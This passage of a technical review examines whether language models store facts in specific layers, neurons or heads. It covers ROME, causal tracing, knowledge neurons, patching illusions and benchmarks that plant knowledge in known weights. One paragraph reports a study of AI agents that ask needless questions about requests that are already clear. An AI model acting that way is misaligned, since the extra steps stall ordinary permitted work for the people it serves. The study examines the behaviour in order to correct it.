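| Llama 3 8B | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
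| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |

At 5,000 edits, all three scores were close to 50% in every model, as one would expect if the models could no longer distinguish the old object from the new one. If the models had gone back to their old facts, efficacy would have returned to its starting level of between 8% and 22%, and the neighbourhood score would have recovered. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the edits had used up the free directions. They could not determine whether GPT-J's recovery at 10,000 edits is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

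They also found that after 2,000 edits the models wrote incoherent text, which the three scores do not detect. A model can evidently rank "Paris" above "Seattle" after a prompt and still be unable to write a sensible paragraph about either. A fault in the text-generation code explained part of the incoherence, but some remained after they replaced that code. It is unclear whether the editing or some other fault is responsible.

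The method also transferred unevenly to other models. Efficacy reached 99.8% in Qwen2.5 3B but only 45.3% in Gemma 2 2B, where accuracy on edited zsRE questions fell to 0.4%. Suresh and Hariharan attribute the failure to a step in Gemma 2 that rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the hidden state, which breaks the simple sum that the algebra assumes. They have not confirmed this explanation. If it is right, the failure concerns the fit between the method and the architecture, and it would be a mistake to conclude from it that Gemma 2 stores its facts somewhere other than in its MLP layers. (Phi-3 failed as well, but it hardly distinguished true from false objects even before the edits, so that result is difficult to interpret.)

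### Attribution at the end of the prompt

More recent tools can search for units smaller than layers. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is meant to represent one concept, which single neurons often do not.

For a given prompt, the researchers treat every active feature at every token as a node in a graph. They estimate how much feature $u$ influences a later feature $v$ by multiplying $u$'s activity by the gradient of $v$ with respect to it, a shortcut for switching $u$ off and measuring the change. Influence can also pass through intermediate features. If the matrix $A$ holds the direct influences, $A^2$ holds those that take two steps, $A^3$ those that take three, and the total is

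$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

They then remove the weaker connections, and what remains is the model's route to the answer, as far as the method can reconstruct it.

On 1,000 CounterFact prompts in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, about half of the remaining features were at the last token of the prompt, and more than 75% were at either that token or the last token of the subject. The features at the subject were mostly in shallow layers, while those at the end of the prompt were in middle to deep layers.

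In GPT-2 XL, causal tracing had found that attention mattered most at the end of the prompt, whereas Liu, Zhong and colleagues find many MLP features there and suggest that these combine the subject with the relation to extract the answer. This doesn't establish that much of the computation happens away from the site that ROME edits, because the two methods measure different things. Tracing measures how much of the answer's probability is recovered by restoring a state, while the share of features in a graph counts each feature once, however much it contributes. The graph also has no nodes for attention, so it can't show whether attention or MLP layers matter more at the last token. Some features would be expected at that token anyway, since every route to the answer has to end there.

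Two of the features appear to represent languages in general. One, in layer 19, favours tokens including "Spanish", "English" and "Arabic", and the other, in layer 24, favours "Korean" and "Japanese". Both were active on prompts about the native languages of two Dutchmen, Thomas Joannes Stieltjes and Arend Lijphart. Neither was active anywhere in the name, or on the rewording "Thomas Joannes Stieltjes was born in".

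Liu, Zhong and colleagues then checked which features identify a particular fact. They compared the features that different prompts activated and tested whether the overlap was high for two wordings of one fact and low for facts about two different subjects. With all the features in Qwen3 8B, this held for 42.1% of the rewordings and 40.9% of the pairs of facts about different subjects. With only the features active at the last subject token, it held for 99.2% and 93.1%. The information that distinguishes facts is therefore concentrated at the subject, which agrees with the third part of Meng and colleagues' hypothesis, even though half of the route lies elsewhere. Some of this result is expected, because two wordings of a fact share the subject's name, and features that respond only to the name would also pass the test.

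SCAN edits facts through transcoder features at the subject. After 1,000 edits in sequence, Qwen3 8B gave the new answer on all edited prompts and 98.3% of paraphrases. SCAN leaves the model's own weights unchanged. It stores altered copies of the features and adds their effect to the hidden state whenever a new prompt activates a sufficiently similar set of features. These edits therefore don't show that a small region of the model's weights holds the fact.

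## Whether edits succeed equally well in other places

Meng and colleagues found that ROME works best, on average, in roughly the layers where causal tracing finds its largest effects. If this is because the model stores its facts in those layers, the match should also hold for individual facts. For example, if tracing finds the largest effect at layer 20 for one fact and at layer 6 for another, an edit at layer 20 should work better on the first fact. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction and found almost no evidence for it.

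### Tracing each fact, then editing at different layers

Hase and colleagues started with about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They measured each layer's tracing effect as the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring it. They then used ROME to write a false version of each fact at nine layers, from the first to the last, and scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the new object's probability that it achieved.

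At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was -0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. If edits worked by replacing what tracing finds, the correlation should have been clearly positive. The negative sign at layer 6 means little. Edits there scored 99% on average, so success varied too little across facts for any measure to predict much.

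The researchers also fitted regressions across all the layers to see what predicts edit success. They compared predictors using R², the share of the variation that a predictor explains. The choice of layer alone gave an R² of 0.947, and the tracing effect alone gave 0.016. The two together gave 0.948, so adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer explained about a tenth of a percentage point more of the variation.

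ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so nearly all the variation between layers must come from failures there. The 0.947 therefore mostly means that the last layer is a bad choice for editing and that the others hardly differ.

Paraphrases make a better test because success on them varies more. The layer alone explained 27.9% of that variation, the tracing effect alone explained 0.1%, and the two together explained 30.3%. Tracing therefore added 2.4 percentage points, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

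Hase and colleagues checked whether their results arose because GPT-J spreads its facts so widely that an edit at any layer hits part of the fact. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, in which at most three layers besides the peak reached half of the peak's effect. The results barely changed (0.927 for the layer alone, 0.929 with tracing added). Locating facts by setting MLP outputs to zero did not help either, and the conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL and for zsRE.

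They also found that the ranking of layers depends on what counts as damage. Before each edit, they had the model write five short texts about what the subject is, and then measured how much the edit lowered the model's probability of producing those texts. By this measure, late layers were generally better places to edit than early ones, roughly the reverse of the trend for the other scores.

### Making the edit resemble the trace

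Because tracing recovers a true answer from a noisy name, while a standard edit installs a false answer for a clear one, Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks, some of them closer to tracing. They ran each task with ROME, with MEMIT and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. Restoring five layers in the trace and editing the same five also makes the two interventions span the same number of layers. The table gives R² for two of the methods.

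| Task | What the edit trains the model to do | ROME: layer alone | ROME: layer and tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: layer alone | Fine-tuning five layers: layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (standard) | Give a false answer | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer it gives when the name is noisy | 0.294 | 0.310 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less probable | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.698 | 0.700 |
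| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more probable | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Fact forcing | Give the true answer although the name is noisy | 0.422 | 0.425 | 0.634 | 0.666 |

Fact forcing, which has the same input and goal as tracing, is the one task where tracing helped noticeably. Even there, it added only about 3 points with fine-tuning and almost nothing with ROME. Perhaps the most surprising result is that tracing didn't noticeably help with erasure, since knowing where a fact is should help in removing it.

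To explain why edits work where tracing finds little, Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is the idea behind the override account. But they note that swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, so the layer at which information enters the running sum should matter. Meng and colleagues had relied on the opposite claim for their conjecture about the middle layers. Hase and colleagues left the question open.

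### Randomly chosen attention heads

Wang and Veitch ran a similar test on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They edited activations to change a general tendency, rather than MLP weights to change single facts, so their experiment is more relevant to the reasoning behind localisation than to where models store facts.

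Wang and Veitch began with an existing method, inference-time intervention. For each head, it trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the head's output whether an answer is true. The 16 heads with the most accurate probes are the supposed site of truthfulness. While the model writes, the method adds a fixed vector to the output of each of these heads. The vector points from the head's average output for false answers towards its average for true ones. This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. Wang and Veitch then did the same with 16 sets of 16 random heads, which did far worse and often had no noticeable effect.

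The random heads might have failed only because the edits to them were bad, so this comparison doesn't establish that the method found the right heads. The method computes its vectors from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads, so a head with a poor probe also gets a poor vector.

Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They fine-tuned the model to prefer true answers to false ones, and restricted the change to the form

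$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + (a \cdot o) \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

Here $r$ is the hidden state after the attention step, $o$ collects the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, $S$ is the set of heads being tested, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ adds to the hidden state. The learned vector $b_h$ determines what each head in $S$ adds, and the learned vector $a$ determines how strongly the head adds it.

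Editing the 16 probed heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output matrices in every layer. But editing the random heads, which had failed before, often worked just as well, so the probed heads' success isn't strong evidence that truthfulness sits in them.

Sixteen heads might give the optimiser too much freedom, so the researchers also tried single heads. Of 24 sampled at random, 5 matched full fine-tuning, and none of the 5 had an accurate probe. The formula restricts $b$ but not $a$, so although a single-head edit writes to only one head, its strength can still depend on the outputs of the other 31 heads in its layer. Every head in the comparison had this advantage, so it doesn't strengthen the case for the probed heads.

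Edits at the probed heads outperformed edits elsewhere only in raising the probability of true answers from a fixed list, and only slightly. These heads may therefore have some connection with what the model can recognise as true, even though they have no special control over what it writes.

### Neurons for grammar and neurons for a wording

Another way to test a supposed storage site is to apply the search that found it to something that isn't a fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* used Dai and colleagues' attribution method to search BERT for the neurons responsible for number agreement, as in "those horses" and "that horse".

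The search found the same neuron, near the top of the model, for every pair of words with "these" or "those". It found another neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". When the researchers set the plural neuron to zero, plural words such as "both" and "several" became less probable, and most singular words became more probable. By the paper's measures of concentration, grammatical number was about as localised as facts, and in the same top layers.

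Setting the neurons to zero changed the model's preferred answer in at most 5.2% of cases. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", a word that isn't plural but often comes before plural nouns. The researchers conclude that MLP neurons hold patterns of which words go together, and that it is a mistake to call these patterns knowledge. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as knowledge. But the method also finds a small set of high-scoring neurons for a rule of grammar, so finding such a set for a fact doesn't show that those neurons store facts.

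ROME can also edit grammar. After researchers used it to change the verb that follows "The authors near the taxi drivers" from "are" to "is", GPT-2 XL used "is" for the authors but still used "are" for pilots near the dancers. The edit's success isn't evidence that the edited matrix had stored a fact about the authors being plural. ROME attached a word to a subject, and it may be doing only that when it edits a fact so that the model answers "Paris".

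Chen and colleagues tested whether different wordings of one fact lead to the same neurons. They pooled the neurons that the search found across all wordings of a fact and calculated the share found for at least two of them. They classed a fact as inconsistent if this share fell below a threshold. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts were inconsistent according to all three search methods they tried, compared with 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, and the three methods are closely related because they use the same kind of gradient calculation. But the overlap for inconsistent facts averaged only about 3% in Llama 3 8B.

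They then erased facts by setting the weights of these neurons to zero. In Llama 3 8B, the results for inconsistent facts were:

| Neurons erased | Success on the original wording | Success on other wordings | Unrelated facts preserved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with high and steady scores across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

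(Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a rise means damage.)

Erasing the neurons for one wording of a fact hardly affected the other wordings, while erasing the neurons for all the wordings harmed the whole model. Chen and colleagues infer that such neurons belong to a query rather than a fact, which they call query localisation. On this view, attention selects which neurons a query uses. They report that suppressing the strongest attention scores for a query lowered the activity of that query's neurons but hardly affected the neurons for other wordings.

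In the last row of the table, erasing only the neurons that score steadily across wordings has most of the effect of erasing the full set, with little of the damage, so part of what the model uses may be common to the wordings. Erasure is also a crude test, since it succeeds on only about a third of the original prompts. Storage in several places fits these results best, but a search method that picks up a lot of noise would also produce low overlap.

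### How the map depends on the way of tracing

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) examined how much the map from causal tracing depends on the experimenter's choices.

The results depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Instead of adding noise to "The Eiffel Tower", an experimenter can replace it with "The Colosseum" and see which states bring back "Paris". Zhang and Nanda did this with 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL. Noise gave a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, but with swapped subjects the peak was hardly noticeable. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

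They suspect that noise disturbs the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact, because such inputs don't occur in training. Their evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads normally attend mostly to the right name. After noise was added at the second "John", they divided their attention between the two names. Restoring the heads that usually guide them then repaired much less of the answer than it did after a swap.

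The maps might also differ because noise hides what kind of thing the subject is, while swapping one landmark for another preserves that information. A layer that mainly adds the information that the subject is a famous building could therefore matter under noise but not under a swap. Both maps would then be correct but would measure different things. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the peak under noise is an illusion, and for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J they found a sharper peak with swaps than with noise.

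The measure of success also changes how much each token appears to matter. When subjects were swapped and success was measured by the probability of the right answer, the last token of the subject, where ROME makes its edits, had 4.33 times as much effect as the middle tokens. The ratio fell to 1.22 when success was measured by the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers. With noise instead of swapped subjects, the same change of measure lowered the ratio from 1.74 to 0.77, so the middle tokens had more effect.

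Restoring several layers together also affects the result: the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one by one. Hase and colleagues describe a further distortion at the edges of the model. When the experimenter restores ten layers at a time, the result for "layer 1" covers only layers 1 to 5, while the result for "layer 5" covers layers 1 to 10. Many traces that would peak at a lower layer with a narrower window therefore peak at layer 5.

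The case against localisation is therefore incomplete. Hase and colleagues located facts with noise and with zeroing, both of which push the model into unfamiliar states. Their results don't rule out that a map made with swapped subjects might predict edit success better.

### Patches that open a route the model wasn't using

Could an intervention succeed at a site that plays no part in the model's normal computation? Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that it could, and give a mechanism. They consider patches that change only one direction in a layer's activity. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the activities on two prompts and $v$ is a vector of length one, patching from A into B gives

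$$a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\, v$$

Researchers often find $v$ by training, keeping whichever direction changes the answer as intended.

A tiny network shows the problem. It has three hidden neurons and copies its input. An input of $x$ produces the activities $(x, 0, x)$, and the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the output is $x$. Only the third neuron does the copying, because the first has an output weight of zero and the second is never active. Suppose we patch along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The activities change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch appears to have transferred the number, but it did not change the third neuron. It used the difference in the first neuron's activity, which has no effect on the output, to activate the normally silent second neuron.

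This can easily happen in MLP layers, because they have more neurons than outputs, so their second matrix ignores many directions. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such a misleading direction in nearly any MLP layer that lies between two components passing information along. They also show that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one change to the weights, the kind ROME makes. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant route through a layer, whether or not the layer stored the fact. This is how they explain Hase and colleagues' result.

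Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the label "illusion" and the evidence. To detect a misleading direction, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of it that the next matrix ignores and check whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third neuron of the tiny network, which both sides regard as the right answer. Patching along the rest of its direction, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects a correct explanation.

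This objection depends on whether the remainder is rescaled to length one. Wu and colleagues say the original code does this, and they expect it to make the failure worse. But with the rescaling, the patch gives exactly 5 and the third neuron passes. The misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes, because in a network with a single output, every direction that has any effect leaves the same remainder. The tiny network shows how a dormant route works, but it is too simple to show whether the test can detect one.

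Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiments is stronger. In the task with two names, the directions found in MLP layers changed the answer as expected in at most 4.2% of cases, though GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a less strict measure, the change in the gap between the two names' scores. Wu and colleagues consider a 4% success rate a failure to find any structure.

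They also hold that a direction that did control the answer would be a discovery about the network, not an illusion. The disagreement is partly about words. On either view, a route that carries information only during an intervention is not evidence of how the model normally recalls a fact. Neither the tiny network nor the name task shows whether ROME's edits use such routes.

### Replies in defence of localisation

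Hase and colleagues defend causal tracing on the grounds that it answers a different question from editing. Tracing shows where hidden states carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where one can intervene to change the answer. This defence is reasonable, but it means that a successful edit can't confirm a trace, and Meng and colleagues had used edits for that purpose. It is also incomplete, because fact forcing brought the two questions close together and tracing still explained little about where edits succeed.

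*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar evidence. It rejects the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not help us change its behaviour. It argues that researchers have looked almost only at MLP layers, and that an account of the whole computation, including attention, would be a better guide. That may be right, but the paper doesn't demonstrate such a guide.

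In ROME's defence, Meng and colleagues never claimed a unique layer, since they thought that any middle layer could hold any fact. This answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't cover GPT-J's first layer or layer 25 of 28, where edits also scored above 96% on the prompt used for the edit. Layers differ more on paraphrases, and in GPT-2 XL Meng and colleagues found that edits in the middle layers generalised best. So there is some reason to call the middle layers a good region for editing on average, but this no longer supports a conclusion about where a particular fact is stored.

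The remaining reply is that a strong optimiser may be able to force any behaviour from any site. If so, success at random heads reflects the optimiser's power, and the model might still store truthfulness in the probed heads. I think this is correct, but success at the probed heads could reflect the optimiser's power just as well.

 

If a search can find an edit that produces the behaviour at any site, its success at the site identified by tracing or probing is not evidence that the fact is stored there. Weaker edits might distinguish better between sites, provided the experimenter doesn't build them from the same measurements used to select the site.

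### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparing edit sites is informative only if the facts, the objective, the kind of component, the number of weights the edit may alter and the size of the change all stay the same. Fine-tuning with a fixed limit on weight changes comes close to this. Hase and colleagues got the same result with it as with ROME, with tracing adding 0.002 to the R² for standard edits at a single layer.

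*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, October 2026), a study of AI agents, shows why the number of weights an edit can change matters. It examined models that ask needless questions when a request is already clear. In each of five models, the researchers found a layer where changing one direction stopped most of these questions. They then trained each model on corrections in two ways, with the same data and settings, once in a band of layers around that site and once in all layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the confined edit met every criterion in all three runs, while training all layers made the model skip too many questions it should have asked. In gemma-2-2b the outcome was reversed, and after the confined edit the model never asked questions, even about ambiguous requests. Widening the band to 18 of gemma's 26 layers solved the problem. The wider band changes both where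 the edit is made and how many weights it can change, so the narrow edit's failure doesn't show that the site was wrong.

Each site also needs its own tuning. Hase and colleagues tuned their methods at layer 6 in GPT-J, which gave that layer an advantage. Other layers still scored above 96%, so this advantage can't explain their main result, though it may have affected the paraphrase scores. Wang and Veitch used higher learning rates for smaller sets of heads, because a rate that suits a thousand heads is too low for one.

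The comparison needs scores that can differ between sites, so success on the edited prompt is not enough. It should also include several random sites and look at each fact separately, since two sites can have similar averages but different results on individual facts.

Researchers could also measure the smallest change that works at each site. A smaller change might be enough at a layer that holds the fact, but it might also be enough at a point that the computation has to pass through, so this measure would not identify a store with certainty either. To find out whether any of these measures tracks storage, researchers need models in which they already know where the knowledge is.

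## Tests in which the storage place or structure is known in advance

If researchers don't know where a model stores a fact, they can check a claimed location against the result of another search method, but both may be wrong even if they agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) call such a check circular in *LACUNA*.

*KLoB* (Ju, Ma and colleagues, 2023) instead checks whether a search method has properties that a correct one should have. The method should select similar weights for different wordings of a fact. The weights it selects for a fact should resemble those for a chain of facts that includes it more than those for unrelated facts. It should also score weights more evenly when the input is random words. But a method could pass the first two checks without finding where the model stores the fact. In one example, the prompts about the country that soppressata comes from and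 about that country's capital both contain the word "soppressata", so a method that found only the weights for recognising this word might do well on both checks.

For a firmer test, researchers can build a task from known parts, or control which weights learn what.

### Removing one concept from an image

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, made 18 classes of images from eight simple concepts. Each class combines one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two outlines (clean or fuzzy). The classes have invented names, such as "dax" for ovals with clean outlines in a horizontal layout. The design specifies which concepts make up each class, but not where a network represents them.

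The tests are based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that thoughts are made of concepts, which must stay the same across combinations and cause behaviour. Lovering and Pavlick applied his criteria to five encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector. Three had already learned from large image collections: a residual network trained on ImageNet, and a residual network and a vision transformer from CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The other two, a residual network and a small convolutional network, learned only from the new images.

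Linear classifiers on top of the encoders identified the class correctly about 98% of the time. Probes for single concepts also worked on classes absent from their training data. Their accuracy was about 75% when each concept had appeared in only one training class, and higher when it had appeared in several.

The modularity test removes one kind of concept, such as layout, and checks that the others remain. The removal method, iterative nullspace projection, finds a direction $w$ in the encoder's output that separates the layouts and flattens the vector along it:

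$$z_{\text{new}} = z - (w \cdot z)\, w$$

where $w$ has length one. Afterwards, a probe should no longer be able to tell horizontal from vertical, while the probes for shape and outline should still be more than 75% accurate. All five encoders largely passed. The exceptions came mostly when the probes and the removal method had seen only one class per concept. In that setting, removing one concept sometimes damaged the others.

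The causality test makes the same change but is based on the class that the classifier names. Without layout, the classifier should still tell a dax from a "blick", which has a different shape, but not from a "slup", which differs only in layout. All five encoders failed this test because the classifier still chose names with the right layout far more often than chance.

The layout could be read from one part of the vector and removed from it, but the classifier could still name the class without that part. The encoder might represent "horizontal oval" as a separate item, alongside "horizontal" and "oval". Or the removal might have been incomplete, since the main results come from a single step of the method and the same information may also lie along other directions. Further steps did not solve this because they damaged all the concepts. The method also removes only what a linear classifier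 can detect, so Lovering and Pavlick had to use linear classifiers throughout. They warn that a better removal method might give a different result.

They also looked inside the encoders for the missing causal link between simple concepts and whole classes. Simple concepts could be read from earlier layers than whole classes could, and the error rates for classes were close to what errors on the concepts that make them up would produce. But in most encoders, class errors and concept errors occurred on different images until the final layer, so it is unclear whether the encoders build the classes from the concepts.

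### Separate subnetworks for separate rules

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for the parts of a task in a network's weights. Their networks were given four images and had to find the one that broke a rule. One rule was that one shape had to be inside another and touching it. A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or learn a single template for the combination.

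After training a network, the researchers froze its weights and searched for the smallest subset that could judge "inside" alone. They then ran two tests:

1. They kept only this subset. If it is a separate part, it should succeed when the odd image breaks the "inside" rule and do worse when the odd image breaks the "touching" rule.
2. They deleted the subset from the full network. The pattern should reverse, with "inside" suffering more than "touching".

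Residual networks for images and a small version of BERT for sentences showed the expected pattern for most rules. In a task that combined the number of shapes with whether they touched, the residual network had a small, separate subnetwork for touching, but its handling of number was more spread out.

The search itself can mislead, because choosing a subset of weights is a way of fitting a network to a task. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the search on networks with random weights. Three of the patterns they had found, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those in the random networks, while the rest did. Pretraining made BERT's subnetworks more consistently separate but did not do so for the image networks.

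A search for separate sets of neurons can also miss separate parts of a network. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks and examined two that require different computations. They looked for a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms only the first task and removing another harms only the second. In networks with tanh activation functions, the double dissociation score was 0.00 when the parts were sets of neurons. It was 0.37 when the parts could be perpendicular directions, each involving many neurons, and 0.47 when the directions didn't have to be perpendicular.

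The researchers knew the parts of these tasks, but they still had to search for where the network handles them. To score a search method directly, they would also need to know the location.

### Planting a sentence in chosen weights

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built a benchmark called INJ, short for injection, that puts information in known locations. They took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% of the value vectors in a model's MLP layers (each belongs to one neuron) and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They used a fresh copy of the model each time, so any new information had to be in the chosen vectors.

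They then gave five search methods the sentence and the altered model. Each method ranked the neurons in every layer, and the researchers counted how many of the planted neurons ranked near the top. Two of the methods, Hard Concrete and Slimming, come from research on shrinking networks. They learn which neurons the model can do without while still reproducing the sentence. The table gives the percentage of planted neurons found.

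| Method | GPT-2 XL, top 1% | GPT-2 XL, top 5% | Pythia 6.9B, top 1% | Pythia 6.9B, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.7 | 48.1 | 36.8 | 76.4 |
| Slimming | 19.3 | 41.1 | 39.9 | 66.5 |
| Switching off neurons one by one | 4.1 | 13.7 | Not run | Not run |
| Attribution, as for knowledge neurons | 4.3 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 27.2 |
| Strength of activity | 2.1 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 27.3 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

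Every method beat chance, but some did much better than others. Dai and colleagues' attribution method for finding knowledge neurons recovered only 4.3% of the planted neurons in GPT-2 XL when it could select as many neurons as the researchers had planted. About 96 of every 100 neurons it selected were therefore unchanged and did not store the new information, though some may still help the model produce the sentence, which also depends on older knowledge of words and grammar.

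Chang and colleagues added a second benchmark, DEL (for deletion), because planted sentences may differ from those that a model memorises in ordinary training. In DEL, the storage location is not known in advance. They collected passages that models could already reproduce almost word for word, 505 for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL. They then switched off the neurons that a method selected for one passage and checked whether the model lost that passage but could still reproduce the others. Switching neurons off gives an experimenter much less freedom than training new weights, so it is harder to make the test succeed at an arbitrary site.

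With Hard Concrete, switching off 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia 6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the target passage's tokens on average. But no method could erase a passage without also harming the model's memory of other passages. The selected neurons evidently matter for the target passage but aren't specific to it. The five methods ranked in the same order on DEL and INJ, which gives some reason to think that rankings from planted sentences also hold for ordinary memories.

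### Reserving a region during training

INJ adds a sentence to a finished model, whereas *Gradient Routing* (2024) controls where a model stores knowledge as it learns. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each weight. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this gradient by a mask that depends on the example, usually with ones where the model may learn from it and zeros where it may not. For instance, the mask could let biology texts update only a few reserved neurons.

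Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. The original version blocks gradients as they travel back through the network's activity, which also disturbs the updates to other weights and still lets some information into weights outside the reserved region. The new variant computes all the gradients first and applies the mask afterwards:

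$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L(x)$ for its error on example $x$, and $\eta$ for the step size. The mask $m(x)$ has one entry per weight, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

Text with a biology label updates only the reserved weights. For some of the text labelled as other topics, the model runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

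They first tried to isolate Spanish in a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled and could update any weight. After they deleted the region reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest in this comparison was still tiny.

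The reason seems to be that once labelled examples had made the reserved weights useful for Spanish, other Spanish examples trained those weights too. When the researchers fed the trained model Spanish text without any mask, the updates were relatively much larger in the reserved weights than elsewhere.

Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. When compared at equal performance on other topics, the model with its reserved region removed was worse at predicting biology text than models that had never seen the biology articles. This held even against a model whose training data also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. Biology facts also appear in articles on other topics, and a filter that removes whole articles misses them. Gradient masking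 required about 5% more computing.

Retraining provides a further check, because a model that has only learned to hide something usually recovers it quickly. The masked model needed 350 steps of retraining on biology to reach the level of an ordinary model, as did the model with the strictest filter. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through RMU, a method for suppressing knowledge after training, needed only 50. This suggests that the biology was largely absent from the masked model's remaining weights. But the researchers measured only how well the models predict text, because the models are too small for meaningful tests of what they can do with such knowledge.

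### Testing editors against planted details

Boglioni and colleagues used gradient masks to test methods meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, split into six groups. The masks restricted each group's details to updating their own random 5% of the eligible weights. The researchers then tried to use each method to remove the details of three groups while keeping those of the other three.

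They scored each method on how it had changed the weights. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the planted region shows more of the expected change than one outside it, so 0.5 means that the method doesn't distinguish between them. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex did no better. A simple method that received the true locations scored 0.915.

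SimNPO, which trains a model away from unwanted answers, suppressed the email addresses almost as well as the method that used the true locations. From the model's answers alone, SimNPO would have seemed to find the right weights.

The difference between the methods appeared when the researchers briefly trained the models on other people's details and then asked for the deleted addresses again. Many addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, some after SimNPO, and the fewest after the method that used the known locations. These results support a link between changing the right weights and removing a fact permanently, although SimNPO resisted the retraining just as well for phone numbers and driver's licences.

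The scores are weaker evidence against AlphaEdit as a way to edit ordinary facts. The planted details sit in single weights scattered at random through the network, whereas AlphaEdit changes whole matrices in a few MLP layers and cannot pick out individual weights. Its scores did not improve when Boglioni and colleagues counted only the matrices it can edit. But no method that works on whole matrices could closely match such a scattered layout, and nobody knows whether ordinary training produces a similar one.

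### Editing a memory that is separate by design

Some recent language models have a lookup memory alongside their usual layers. It holds a learned vector for each short run of tokens (an n-gram). When the model reaches "Alex" in "the employer of Alex", it looks up and uses the vectors for the runs that end there, such as "of Alex". Switching off this memory in DeepSeek's Engram model harms its ability to answer factual questions much more than its ability to answer from a text in the prompt.

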